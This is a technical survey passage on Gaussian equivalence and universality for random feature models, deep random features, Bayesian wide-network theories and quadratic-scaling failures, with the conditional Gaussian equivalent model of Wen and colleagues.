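Strong convexity guarantees that swapping one example moves the fitted output weights only slightly. Without it, the weights can move far even when the minimum value barely changes. Montanari and Saeed, in *Universality of empirical risk minimization*, control only the minimum value. They change all the features gradually from Gaussian to real, rather than swapping one example at a time, using sin(t) times the real features plus cos(t) times the Gaussian ones, and bound the change in a smoothed version of the minimum value along the way.

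Their central condition is that the fit is restricted to a *domain of Gaussianity*, a set of output weights for which the prediction on a fresh input is uniformly close to Gaussian. For random features, this set consists of all θ of bounded length in which no weight exceeds a constant times p^(−α), for some α > 0. The activation must be smooth, with μ_0 = 0, but need not be odd. The labels may depend on several directions of the input.

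A counterexample shows why the condition matters. It has p independent features that are each +1 or −1, a weight vector θ of length 1, and a loss that is zero when the prediction is exactly +1 or −1 and positive nearby. Putting all the weight on one feature gives zero training error. With Gaussian features, the predictions are spread over a continuous range, and the training error stays above a positive constant if there are enough examples per feature. The training errors differ even though the features have the same mean and covariance in both models, because the best fit to the ±1 features uses only one of them, so its predictions are not Gaussian.

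The restriction to small weights is unnecessary in some cases. If p exceeds n by a fixed percentage and there is no penalty, the model has many exact minima. Montanari and Saeed prove that if any of these minima has bounded length, some minimum has only small weights. The random feature model can then reach a training error near zero if and only if the Gaussian model can.

The many minima of the training error can make different predictions, and so have different test errors. One theorem therefore concerns the smallest test error among all output weights that nearly minimise the training error. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) singles out this result in its survey of the field. Other theorems give the test error of the minimiser itself, under conditions that one can check in the Gaussian model alone. *On double-descent in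 uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* notes that the same work also covers the free energy, which averages over all output weights and gives more influence to those with lower training error.

In a simulation with n = 200 and d = 100, Montanari and Saeed used tanh neurons and also passed the final prediction through tanh, which makes the squared loss non-convex in θ. The training and test errors closely matched those of the Gaussian model as p varied. They did not restrict the output weights, but checked that the largest fitted weight was small relative to the length of θ.

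If the target can depend on several directions, it may be a function such as sign(x_1x_2), for which a linear prediction is useless. Replacing x by −x leaves the label unchanged but reverses the sign of the linear part of the prediction. So if the constant part is zero, the error rate in the surrogate is 50 per cent, however the output weights were fitted.

### Deep random features

The random feature model extends to deeper networks in which several hidden layers keep their random initial weights and only the last layer is trained. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, proved Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression in this setting, at linear scaling and with all layer widths proportional to d. The proof covers targets that are linear functions of the same features from the last hidden layer, plus noise.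 It requires activations that are Lipschitz and have mean zero at every layer.

They conjectured that the equivalence holds for general convex losses and for targets produced by a different random network, and they tested this numerically. In simulations with d = 1,000 and two hidden layers, the results of ridge and logistic regression agreed closely with the predicted learning curves.

In the equivalent model, each layer turns its input h into

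κ_1 Wh/√m + κ_* ξ,

where W is the layer's weight matrix, m is the number of entries in h, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The constants κ_1 and κ_* play the roles of μ_1 and μ_*, adjusted for the variance of the layer's input. The composition of such layers is one linear map of x plus accumulated noise.

This decomposition explains two peaks in the test error as the training set grows. The first is at n = d, where the linear signal has just enough dimensions to fit the training labels. The second is at n = p, where p is now the width of the last hidden layer and the noise has just enough dimensions to fit them. More noise lowers the first peak, because it acts as regularisation, and raises the second. The effect of depth depends on the activation. In simulations with one to six hidden layers of width 4d, adding tanh layers raised the peak at n = d and lowered the one at n = 4d. Adding layers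 with a slightly amplified linear activation, clipped at ±2.2, did the opposite.

For the squared loss, *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features* (Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2024) removes the requirement that the target and the trained network share their hidden layers. Its theorem covers Gaussian inputs and any Lipschitz feature map with mean zero, with labels generated by another such map. The test error then matches the formula for Gaussian features with the same covariances, up to an error of order 1/√n. The proof again removes one example at a time. It is simpler than the swapping argument because the ridge solution is explicit, and it mainly requires quadratic expressions in the features to stay close to their averages.

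The hidden weights in this theorem can be correlated within and across layers. For a class of such networks, the paper gives approximate covariances that again correspond to linear maps plus noise. If the hidden weights are independent, as in the 2023 model, the covariance between the network's and the target's features comes entirely from the linear maps. Extra random layers therefore change the strength of the linear signal and the amount of noise, but at linear scaling the network still learns only the linear part of its target.

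## The assumption in Bayesian theories of trained networks

In the random feature model, only the output weights depend on the training data, whereas in Bayesian theories all the weights do. These theories start from a Gaussian prior over all the weights, which plays the same role as the random initialisation, and condition it on the training set. The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over trained networks. Computing averages over the posterior involves first averaging over the prior, which again requires knowing how a neuron with random Gaussian weights responds to a given function of the input.

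Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, study the network

f(x) = (1/√p) Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x),

so the output weights are θ_j = v_j/√p. In the simplest version of the prior, w_j ~ N(0, I/d) and v_j ~ N(0, 1/λ). The posterior probability of a network is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by

exp(−(β/2) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i))²).

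As β grows, the posterior concentrates on networks that fit the training labels exactly. Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and a little noise added at each step, samples from this posterior if it runs long enough. The theory therefore describes networks at the end of a long, noisy training run, but not how they changed during it.

### Integrating out one neuron

Everything follows from the normalising constant of the posterior, which is the prior average of the exponential above. The squares in the exponent couple all the neurons. A Fourier transform removes the coupling at the price of one auxiliary variable s_i per training example, after which the average over the v_j is an ordinary Gaussian integral. Each neuron then contributes a factor exp(−q²/2), with

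q = (1/√(λp)) Σ_i s_i σ(w·x_i).

The neurons are independent under the prior, so together they contribute the average of exp(−q²/2) over w, raised to the power p. Computing this average requires the distribution of q over random w.

Up to a constant, q is a feature function evaluated on a finite training set, for a function g that takes the value s_i at x_i. At the point that dominates the integral, s_i is the residual y_i − f(x_i) multiplied by β and the imaginary unit, so q again measures the neuron's response to the network's own error.

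Pacelli and colleagues assume that q is Gaussian. For an activation with μ_0 = 0, its mean is zero and its variance is

Q = (1/(λp)) Σ_{i,k} s_i K_ik s_k,

where K_ik is the average of σ(w·x_i)σ(w·x_k) over w, the kernel of the untrained network. The average of exp(−q²/2) is then 1/√(1 + Q), and the p neurons reduce to the single factor (1 + Q)^(−p/2).

This is claim (b) on a finite sample, and it does not require claim (a). The kernel K contains every Hermite part of the activation. The earlier calculation with random residuals showed that such a sum can be close to Gaussian even when a quarter of its variance is nonlinear in w.

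### The Breuer–Major theorem

Pacelli and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with Breuer and Major's 1983 central limit theorem for sums of a nonlinear function of correlated Gaussian variables. Here the variables are h_i = w·x_i, one for each training example. For any inputs, they are jointly Gaussian over random w, with covariance C_ik = x_i·x_k/d.

The condition on the activation involves its Hermite rank R, the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero Hermite coefficient. ReLU and tanh have rank 1, and z² − 1 has rank 2. In its original form, the theorem takes an infinite stationary sequence, in which the covariance of two variables depends only on how far apart they are. If σ(h_i) has mean zero and finite variance, and if

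Σ_k |C_1k|^R is finite,

then (1/√n) Σ_i σ(h_i) converges to a Gaussian variable. The power R appears because, as in the covariance formula for two neurons, higher-degree parts of σ respond more weakly to small correlations. If σ starts at a high degree, the sum therefore behaves more like a sum of independent variables.

Training examples do not form a stationary sequence, and the s_i give them unequal weights. Pacelli and colleagues therefore use an extension by Bardet and Surgailis (2013). It mainly requires Σ_i |C_ik|^R to stay below a fixed bound for every example k, but also requires the weights to vary gradually along the sequence.

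Strong correlations can make the sum non-Gaussian. Di Lillo, Maini and Marinucci (2026), in *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks*, summarise the classical results for positive correlations that decay as distance^(−α) in a space of D dimensions. The limit is Gaussian if α > D/R, and usually also at equality. If α < D/R and R is at least 2, the limit is a non-Gaussian variable, much like the chi-squared terms that shared overlaps produced in earlier examples. With R = 1, slow decay is less harmful, because the dominant term is then linear in Gaussian variables and so is itself Gaussian. (Di Lillo and colleagues prove a similar transition for infinitely wide random networks as their depth grows.)

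### The number of examples the theorem allows

For inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the correlation between two examples is about 1/√d, so the sum in the main condition is of order n/d^(R/2). It stays bounded in the following ranges:

| Hermite rank | Range of n | Size of the bound at d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to order √d | 28 |
| 2 | up to order d | 784 |
| 3 | up to order d^(3/2) | about 22,000 |

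The last column indicates only the scale, because the theorem does not specify the constants. For the usual activations, which have rank 1, the guarantee stops holding at a number of examples far too small to be interesting.

Pacelli and colleagues consider this limit too pessimistic and defend the theory for n up to order d. They give two examples of rank 1. For a linear activation, q is exactly Gaussian for every n. For the activation z + a(z² − 1), they calculate the distribution of q directly and find that it becomes Gaussian as n and d grow in proportion, provided the inputs are standard Gaussian and all the s_i are equal. They expect the same whenever the s_i are all of order one.

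The decomposition of the activation suggests why. The linear part of q is Gaussian whatever the correlations. The rest has rank 2 or more, and the condition on the correlations does hold for it when n is proportional to d. For one hidden layer, they conjecture that the final result is exact in the limit.

If, for example, s_1 = 1 and all the other s_i are zero, q is a multiple of a single neuron's output, which is not Gaussian. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such configurations contribute negligibly to the integral.

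The imaginary factor causes a less obvious difficulty. At the values of s_i that dominate the integral, q² is negative, so exp(−q²/2) becomes a growing exponential. Its average can depend heavily on rare weight vectors for which |q| is exceptionally large, and we can infer little about these vectors from convergence to a Gaussian distribution.

### A kernel with one adjustable scale

To see what the assumption implies, suppose each neuron's n outputs on the training set form a Gaussian vector with covariance K. Given the v_j, the network's outputs are then Gaussian with covariance (‖v‖²/p)K. Under the prior, ‖v‖²/p equals V/λ, where V has mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/p), so the network is a Gaussian process with one random scale.

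For a wide network, V is almost exactly 1 before training. But if n is comparable to p, there are enough labels to move it. Write a = n/p and

S = (λ/n) y·K⁻¹y,

which is close to 1 if the labels look like a typical draw from the infinitely wide network's prior. Larger values mean that the labels are bigger or rougher than a typical draw. When the network fits the labels exactly, the most probable value of V is

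V = ½ [√((a − 1)² + 4aS) − (a − 1)].

Pacelli and colleagues obtain the same formula from their integral. If p is much larger than n, V = 1, which recovers the Gaussian process limit. If n = p, V = √S, so the kernel doubles when S = 4.

The mean prediction for a new input x is k(x)·K⁻¹y, where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. This is ordinary kernel regression with the kernel of the untrained network. Multiplying the whole kernel by V does not change the mean, only the spread of predictions across the posterior. A finite network therefore has a lower expected error than an infinite one if S < 1 and a higher one if S > 1.

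Training the hidden layer therefore achieves very little in this theory. Together with the earlier results on kernels and random features, this implies that the trained network still learns only the linear part of its target at linear scaling when the inputs have no preferred direction, even though the Gaussian assumption keeps the full nonlinear covariance.

Pacelli and colleagues also connect the result to Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The factor (1 + Q)^(−p/2) has the form of a multivariate Student's t density in the variables s_i. Because this factor is the Fourier transform of the output distribution, the outputs are a Gaussian vector with a gamma-distributed variance, whereas a Student's t vector has an inverse-gamma-distributed variance. In both cases, all the examples share one random scale.

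Repeating the replacement at each layer of a deeper network gives one scale per layer. This needs a further approximation, which ignores correlations between neurons within each layer after the first.

### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR10

Pacelli and colleagues tested the theory on two regression tasks with labels 0 and 1. One task was to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, and the other was to tell cars from planes in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, which they converted to 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. The networks had one hidden layer and used the error function, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. After Langevin training had settled, the researchers averaged the test loss over 450 samples and compared it with the formula for different widths and training set sizes.

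As predicted, the test loss rose with width when S was below 1 and fell when S was above 1. Increasing λ lowered the loss at every width, and when λ was large, the loss no longer depended on width. The training sets contained up to 3,000 images, well above √784 = 28, so the theory worked far outside the range that the theorem guarantees for this activation.

They also trained deeper ReLU networks on 100 examples, with ten times as many neurons per layer as examples. The finite networks beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, and these were the cases with S below 1.

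The predicted mean is that of kernel regression, so tasks on which kernel regression does well test the Gaussian assumption only weakly. A target that kernel regression cannot learn from the available examples is a stronger test.

### When wide networks reduce to linear models

A separate line of work studies how well any method could learn a target that is itself a wide random network. The Bayes-optimal learner knows the target's architecture and the distribution of its weights, and no training algorithm can achieve a lower expected squared error.

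Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, expand such a target by degree. With μ_0 = 0, a target with p neurons, weights w_j and output weights v_j/√p is

μ_1 u·x + (a quadratic function of x) + …, where u = (1/√p) Σ_j v_j w_j.

As before, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn u but not the quadratic part. If p is also proportional to d, the hidden layer has pd weights, on the order of d², so the data cannot determine the individual neurons either. The rest of the target therefore acts as noise with variance μ_*², and the problem becomes learning a noisy linear function.

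Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová conjectured this reduction in 2023. Camilli, Tieplova, Barbier and others have since proved it in two papers, one of which contains the deep equivalence principle described earlier. Unlike the theorems for random features, the reduction covers networks in which all the weights are trained.

For a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, for example, no method can bring the expected squared error below μ_*² ≈ 0.091, or 27 per cent of the target's variance, when n is proportional to d, however large the ratio n/d. The result depends on the target having many neurons that each contribute little, so it does not cover a target that depends on a single direction.

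### Learning with as many examples as weights

The reduction ends when n grows like d² while p stays proportional to d. The number of examples is then comparable to the number of weights, a regime that Barbier and colleagues call the interpolation regime. (In the quadratic scaling of random feature models, p grows like d² as well.)

Their theory assumes that the outputs of the target and of several networks drawn from the posterior, all evaluated on the same new input, are jointly Gaussian in the limit. This assumption does not cover the outputs of single neurons, and it does not require a neuron's response to the error to be linear or Gaussian.

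Earlier equivalence principles also assume Gaussian outputs, but they use the covariance of a model that is linear in the input. This choice rules out nonlinear learning from the start. If the output weights are ±1 with mean zero, before division by √p, Barbier and colleagues' covariance between a trained network and the target is

μ_1² + μ_2² R_2 + μ_3² m³ + μ_4² m⁴ + ….

R_2 measures how well the network has learned the quadratic part of the target as a whole. The overlap m measures how closely each trained neuron aligns with a particular neuron of the target. Both lie between 0 and 1. A linear covariance contains only the first term, so it cannot reflect any improvement in R_2 or m. Other researchers had attributed the failure of Gaussian equivalence in this regime to non-Gaussian corrections. Barbier and colleagues argue that the outputs are still Gaussian but that the covariance was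 wrong.

Their theory predicts two phases as n/d² increases. In the first, m = 0 and the network learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target without identifying any target neuron. For the shifted ReLU, learning both parts perfectly would reduce the error from 0.091 to about 0.011. With tanh, which has no quadratic part, the network can learn only the linear part in this phase. In the second phase, each neuron specialises by aligning with one neuron of the target, m becomes positive, and all the higher degrees become learnable at once. If the target's output weights differ in size, the neurons with the largest weights specialise first.

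Specialisation breaks claim (a). At a specialised neuron, the target's feature function contains a term F(m)/√p from the matching target neuron, where F is the power series in the overlap given earlier. The linear contributions of all the other target neurons add up to the same order, 1/√p, so the nonlinear part of the feature function is no longer negligible. The network's output can still be Gaussian, because it is a sum over about d neurons, none of which dominates.

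The simulations directly support the assumption. In one experiment with d = 300, 150 hidden neurons and 270,000 examples, Barbier and colleagues sampled shifted-ReLU networks from the posterior. On 50,000 test inputs, the target's outputs and the part of the trained network's outputs uncorrelated with the target both closely matched the predicted Gaussian distributions. They also compared the joint moment generating function of the two outputs, which depends on more than their variances, with its predicted value and found an average relative error of 1.5 per cent.

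In another experiment, with d = 150 and 75 hidden neurons, the researchers compared trained networks with random feature models that had about three times as many parameters. The optimally trained networks had lower test errors for both ReLU and tanh(2x). But the researchers found these networks by starting the sampler close to the target. They argue that, for many targets, the time needed to reach the specialised phase grows exponentially with d. In their tests, practical algorithms often got stuck in unspecialised solutions, especially when the target's output weights took discrete values. The theory therefore gives the best achievable error, which ordinary training may never reach.

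### Neurons that specialise on one feature

If the target depends on one direction, specialisation can begin with far fewer examples. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) studies the target y(x) = He_3(u·x) for two-layer networks with the error function as activation. It considers the probability that a network drawn from the prior is already well aligned with the target. The lower this probability, the more examples are needed before the posterior favours such networks. The number required is at least of the order of minus the logarithm of the probability.

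Apart from constants in the prior, their calculation contains the average over w of

exp(T² φ_y(w)²/(2p)), raised to the power p,

where T is a real number that sets the required alignment. This is the one-neuron average from the Gaussian theory, with the target in place of the residual and a growing exponential. The tails of the feature function now matter.

With t = w·u, the feature function is proportional to

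(t/√(1 + 2‖w‖²))³.

The function φ_y(w) has no linear part. At d = 100, its standard deviation over random weights is about 0.0007, but it reaches about 0.08 for a neuron that has t = 1 and is otherwise typical. Such neurons are extremely rare, with a prior density proportional to exp(−dt²/2). But if T² is a large enough multiple of pd, the gain in the exponential outweighs the low prior density. The average then has a second peak at an overlap of order one, which a Gaussian fitted to typical values of φ_y(w) does not capture.

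Solving for the exact distribution is difficult in most networks, so Rubin and colleagues also developed a simpler scaling argument. It compares the costs of different patterns in the hidden layer, and the cheapest one predicts both what the neurons do and how many examples they need. For this target the costs, up to constant factors, are:

| Pattern | Cost | Lowest cost | If p is proportional to d |
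|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons keep the prior distribution | d³ | d³ | d³ |
| All neurons stay Gaussian, with variance along u increased by a factor D | pD + (d/D)³ | (pd)^(3/4) | d^(3/2) |
| M neurons specialise on u | dM + p/M | √(pd) | d |

The last pattern has the smallest total when p is proportional to d. Each specialised neuron adds about d to the prior term, because a large overlap with u is so unlikely under the prior. But a few such neurons lower the other term by giving the network a feature σ(u·x) that correlates strongly with the target. The total is smallest with about √(p/d) of them, a vanishing fraction of the hidden layer. The first pattern has the smallest total only if p is much larger than d⁵, so for this target the Gaussian process description needs an enormous width.

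Experiments with Langevin training agreed with these predictions. The number of examples at which the network began to align with the target grew in proportion to d, and the number of specialised neurons in proportion to √(p/d). The measured distribution of w·u also matched the calculation based on the growing exponential.

Under a theory that only rescales the kernel, learning this target would take about d³ examples, so the exceptional configurations are not negligible here. The reduction to linear models still holds for the targets it covers, because their nonlinear part is spread over about d neurons. Aligning one neuron with one of those target neurons recovers only a small share of the target, whereas a few aligned neurons are enough to represent the target considered here.

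How neurons specialise depends on the activation function. The error function is bounded, so making a neuron's weights very large has little benefit, and several neurons have to specialise. A ReLU neuron's output grows with the length of its weight vector. For ReLU networks trained to classify the parity of two input signs, two patterns are equally favourable under the scaling argument: many neurons with moderate weights, or a few whose weights grow as (p/d)^(1/4). Rubin and colleagues observed the second pattern in their experiments, with the predicted growth in weight size.

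## Failure when neurons and examples grow as the square of the dimension

Training can align a few neurons with a nonlinear target. Neurons that keep their random initial weights can also learn such a target if there are enough of them, which for quadratic targets means a number comparable to d². At that scale, Gaussian equivalence starts to fail for some targets.

### Counting quadratic functions

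The quadratic functions of d inputs fill about d²/2 dimensions. The quadratic part of a neuron, μ_2 He_2(w·x), is a single vector in this space, so the quadratic parts of p neurons span at most p dimensions. Since the weights are random with no preferred direction, the neurons can represent at most about 2p/d² of a typical quadratic function. At d = 100, this limit is 4 per cent for 200 neurons and about half for 2,500.

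The share in an actual network is smaller, because the output weights also have to make the neurons' linear parts cancel, and the higher-degree parts add an error. For ReLU neurons, a purely quadratic target, d = 100 and unlimited data, the earlier formula for the best achievable error gives approximately:

| Neurons | Upper limit from the count | Share a ReLU network can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4% | 2% |
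| 2,500 | 50% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 68% |
| 20,000 | 100% | 95% |

For a fixed g, φ_g(w) depends on one neuron only, so it is as close to linear with 20,000 neurons as with 200. In the earlier ReLU example with equal linear and quadratic parts, the quadratic part supplies only 0.6 per cent of the variance of φ_g at d = 100. But the sum of its squares over all neurons is about μ_2² · 2p/d², which does not vanish when p is proportional to d². Claim (a) can therefore be highly accurate even when the small remainder it leaves out contains much of what the network can learn.

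The Gaussian surrogate has to change for the same reason. At linear scaling, it can treat the quadratic parts of different neurons as independent noise because their covariances are tiny. At quadratic scaling there are so many pairs of neurons that these covariances matter collectively. Wen and colleagues therefore use a surrogate that keeps them:

σ(w_j·x) → μ_0 + μ_1 w_j·g + μ_2 w_j·Gw_j + μ_{>2} z_j.

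Here g is a standard Gaussian vector, and G is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. The term z_j is independent noise, and μ_{>2}² is the sum of μ_k² over all degrees k above two.

The quadratic part of a real neuron has the same form, with the matrix (xxᵀ − I)/√2 in place of G. The entries of this matrix have the same variances as those of G and are also uncorrelated. However, they all depend on the same d inputs, whereas the surrogate draws about d²/2 independent numbers. This difference does not affect the distribution of the prediction for most output weights, but it does for those that emphasise the square of the input along one direction.

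### Two targets with the same Gaussian equivalent

Wen and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two sets of labels. The single-index labels depend on one direction u:

y = 1 + 2He_2(u·x) + He_3(u·x).

The random-polynomial labels are

y = 1 + 2q_2(x) + q_3(x),

where q_2 combines all the quadratic Hermite products with random coefficients, scaled so that q_2 has variance 1, and q_3 does the same for the cubic ones. At d = 50, there are 1,275 quadratic products and 22,100 cubic ones. The two sets of labels have the same mean and the same variance at each degree, and the Gaussian equivalent model predicts the same errors for both.

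The simulations use ReLU neurons, d = 50, n = 1,250 and a ridge penalty of strength 0.001. The training loss is either the squared loss or the hinge loss, which is common in classification. The test loss is either the squared loss or the zero-one loss, which counts misclassified examples. The table shows whether the Gaussian equivalent model predicted the test error correctly:

| Training loss | Test loss | Random polynomial | Single index |
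|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Yes | Yes |
| Squared | Zero-one | Yes | No |
| Hinge | Squared | Yes | No |
| Hinge | Zero-one | Yes | No |

Both sets of labels have nonlinear parts of the same size, so nonlinearity alone does not cause the failure. The two sets differ in whether the nonlinear part is concentrated along one direction or spread over many.

### Why one predictor stays Gaussian

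To isolate the cause, Wen and colleagues replace the random neurons with the full set of quadratic Hermite polynomials, which is roughly the limit of infinitely many neurons with activation He_2. A predictor in this model corresponds to a symmetric matrix B:

f(x) = (x·Bx − tr B)/√2.

Suppose the target has the same form, with a matrix B_* whose squared entries add up to 1. When n is proportional to d², ridge regression recovers only part of the target, and its solution is

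B = αB_* + E.

The number α measures how much of the target the fit has recovered, and E is an error matrix orthogonal to B_*. The error comes from many random examples with no preferred direction, so it is spread over many directions and the largest eigenvalue of E vanishes as d grows. The earlier kurtosis formula for quadratic forms then implies that the contribution of E to the prediction is nearly Gaussian. Whether the contribution of αB_* is also nearly Gaussian depends on the target.

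If all the eigenvalues of B_* are small, as they are for random coefficients, the target is nearly Gaussian too. The target and the prediction are then jointly Gaussian in the limit.

If the target is He_2(u·x), then B_* is the rank-one matrix uuᵀ, and the prediction is approximately

α He_2(u·x) + ν × (an independent standard Gaussian variable),

where ν² is the sum of the squared entries of E. The α term is a chi-squared variable shifted to have mean zero. It does not average out as d grows, because it depends on a single input direction. When α = ν, for example, the excess kurtosis of the prediction is 3.

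The mean and covariance of the target and the prediction still match those of the Gaussian model, so the squared test error is the same. Other test losses depend on more than these moments. Suppose the task is to predict the sign of He_2(u·x), and the prediction has a correlation of 0.9 with He_2(u·x). The earlier formula for jointly Gaussian variables gives an error rate of 14.4 per cent, but the chi-squared part raises it to about 16.3 per cent.

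The earlier leave-one-out argument explains the effect of the training loss. Each training example affects the minimum of the objective through its label y and the prediction t that the network makes for it after training on the other examples. The average effect depends only on means and covariances when the loss is squared, but with other losses it also depends on the shape of the joint distribution of y and t. With those losses, a chi-squared part in t therefore changes the trained output weights, and can change even the squared test error.

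At linear scaling, the fit cannot produce such a part. The coefficient of He_2(u·x) in the prediction is

μ_2 Σ_j θ_j (w_j·u)².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most μ_2 ‖θ‖ times the square root of Σ_j (w_j·u)⁴. For random weights, that square root is about √(3p)/d. With ReLU and p = d, the bound is 0.49‖θ‖/√d, which tends to zero as d grows because the ridge penalty keeps ‖θ‖ bounded. With p = d²/2, the bound is 0.35‖θ‖ in every dimension.

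### When the equivalence survives

The Gaussian equivalent model matches the covariance between the features and a signal that generates the labels, but there can be several ways to choose the signal. If the labels are a function of He_2(u·x), the signal could be either He_2(u·x) or u·x. A precise condition on the labels has to account for this choice. Wen and colleagues point out that at linear scaling the equivalence holds for the signal u·x, which is Gaussian, but fails for He_2(u·x), which is not.

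At quadratic scaling, neither u·x nor He_2(u·x) works in general as the surrogate's signal. The variable u·x is uncorrelated with the quadratic part of every neuron. In a jointly Gaussian model it would therefore be independent of these parts, and the surrogate could not learn He_2(u·x). Choosing He_2(u·x) preserves the covariance with the features but gives the signal the wrong distribution. For the squared loss, only the covariance between features and labels has to be right, so the labels themselves can serve as the signal, even if they are far from Gaussian.

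Wen and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a canonical decomposition. They write the label as a function of finitely many components plus independent noise. Each component is a Hermite polynomial of a single degree, with variance 1 and an approximately Gaussian distribution. By the Fourth Moment Theorem of Nualart and Peccati, such a polynomial approaches a Gaussian as d grows if and only if its fourth moment approaches 3. A linear component u·x always meets this condition, and a quadratic one meets it if the largest eigenvalue of its matrix vanishes as d grows.

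He_2(u·x) does not qualify as a component, so a label that depends on it has the linear component u·x instead. If the matrix of a quadratic target is uuᵀ plus a matrix with small eigenvalues, the decomposition contains the linear component u·x and a quadratic component for the second matrix.

With this decomposition, the ordinary Gaussian equivalent model remains correct at quadratic scaling in two cases:

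- The decomposition contains no linear component.
- The training loss and the test loss are both squared.

The condition on linear components applies to the variables that generate the label, not to the linear part of the label itself. The single-index labels in the simulation have no linear Hermite part, but they violate the condition because they are a function of u·x. A product such as (u·x)q(x), where q is a nearly Gaussian polynomial of a single degree, can also violate it.

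A linear component does not always change the errors. Suppose the labels are sign(u·x) and the loss, like the logistic loss, stays the same when the label and the prediction both change sign. Reflecting all the inputs and initial weights along u leaves every neuron's output unchanged but reverses the labels, so all the fitted output weights change sign, and so does the coefficient of He_2(u·x). The reflected problem is as likely as the original, so this coefficient is zero on average, and we should expect no chi-squared part in the limit.

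### The conditional Gaussian equivalent model

The remedy in Wen and colleagues is to keep the linear components of the decomposition exact and make only the rest of the input Gaussian. For labels that depend on s = u·x, the conditional Gaussian equivalent model replaces the output of neuron j with

μ_0 + μ_1 (w_j·u)s + μ_2 (w_j·u)² He_2(s) + a Gaussian remainder.

The variable s also generates the label. The remainder is independent of s and has the form of the ordinary surrogate, without the parts that depend on u alone. The model is therefore a high-dimensional Gaussian vector plus two exact functions of s, which are s itself and He_2(s). Since s is Gaussian, He_2(s) is the only non-Gaussian term.

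If the decomposition contains several linear components, the model keeps all of them and every quadratic Hermite polynomial in them. For example, three linear components give three linear and six quadratic functions.

The model can discard the exact form of everything else:

- **Higher powers of s.** The coefficient of He_3(s) in the prediction is at most of order √(p/d³), by the same argument as for He_2. It vanishes at quadratic scaling, so the cubic part of the target acts as noise. When n and p grow like d³ or faster, a conditional model would have to keep higher-degree terms too.
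- **Products of s with other directions.** A product s(v·x), with v perpendicular to u, depends on s but is uncorrelated with it. The proof shows that the total contribution of such products to the prediction is negligible, so an independent Gaussian variable can take the place of each one.

Because most of the model is still Gaussian, the standard tools for convex losses apply once s is fixed. They reduce the training and test errors to a minimax problem in a few variables, which a computer can solve.

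Wen and colleagues compared the resulting predictions with simulations of binary classification. In one experiment, d was 30, n was 2,250 and the labels were the sign of He_2((x_1 + x_2)/√2). The true class boundary consists of two parallel hyperplanes, which no linear classifier can reproduce. The conditional model described the boundary learned by the random feature model.

Another experiment measured how many neurons a network needs to classify every training example correctly. With d = 50 and n = 1,125, purely random labels require half as many neurons as examples. The required number changes when the labels carry a signal. The conditional model predicted it closely over a range of signal strengths, while the ordinary Gaussian equivalent model predicted it incorrectly. The conditional model also reproduced the peak in the test loss of nearly unpenalised logistic regression as the number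 of neurons grows.

### Replacing the features in two phases

The proof extends Lindeberg's method, which swaps real examples for Gaussian ones one at a time. The proof uses an intermediate model that keeps the linear and quadratic parts of every neuron exact and replaces the parts of degree three and above with independent noise. It swaps in two phases, first from the random feature model to the intermediate model, then from the intermediate model to the conditional model.

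In each phase, Wen and colleagues follow the pattern of Hu and Lu's proof, which requires the fitted output weights to stay in a set where each swap has little effect. This set has to be different for each phase.

The phase that replaces the higher degrees requires that no output weight exceed about d^(−1/4), up to logarithms. This bound is loose, because the typical size is 1/√p, or about 1/d. To check the bound for a given neuron, the proof removes that neuron, refits the model and compares the minimum values of the objective.

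The proof also requires Σ_j θ_j and the vector μ_1 Σ_j θ_j w_j to be bounded. The covariance matrix of the features has one eigenvalue of order d², from the constant parts of the neurons, and d eigenvalues of order d, from the linear parts. An output weight vector of ordinary size along one of the corresponding eigenvectors would produce very large predictions. Its training loss would then exceed that of the zero predictor, so the fit does not select it.

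The phase that replaces the quadratic parts is harder. It requires the largest eigenvalue of

Σ_j θ_j w_j w_jᵀ

to vanish, once we remove the directions that the conditional model keeps exact. This matrix describes the quadratic part of the prediction, so the condition rules out a chi-squared part along any of the remaining directions. The fit could in principle single out any of them, which means that the proof has to control them all at once. It deletes one direction from all the inputs and initial weights, refits the model and compares the result with the original fit, with bounds that hold for every direction simultaneously.

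The theorem assumes more than the simulations suggest is necessary. The activation must be a polynomial of fixed degree, and its linear coefficient μ_1 must shrink like d^(−c), with c between 0 and 1/2. Wen and colleagues describe the condition on μ_1 as technical, and the model can still learn the linear part of the target. The loss must be convex and smooth, and the ridge penalty cannot shrink faster than a power of 1/log d. The result for the test error also needs a smooth test loss and a more strongly curved training loss. The theorem therefore does not cover the experiment with ReLU, the hinge loss and the zero-one loss, where the evidence for the conditional model is numerical.

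### Ridge regression at other scalings

For the squared loss, Gaussian equivalence extends well beyond quadratic scaling. According to Wen and colleagues, *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* proves it for ridge regression when n and p grow as different powers of d, and related results hold for arbitrary targets. In each case the surrogate must keep the covariances of every degree the network can learn.

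Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, calculate full learning curves with the non-rigorous replica method. The overlaps between neurons, raised to the power k, form a p × p matrix whose rank is generally the smaller of p and d^k/k!. If p is much smaller than d^k, the matrix is close to the identity, and the degree-k parts of the neurons act as independent noise. If p is comparable to d^k or larger, the network can use these parts. A network with about d^L neurons therefore behaves like a noisy polynomial of degree L.

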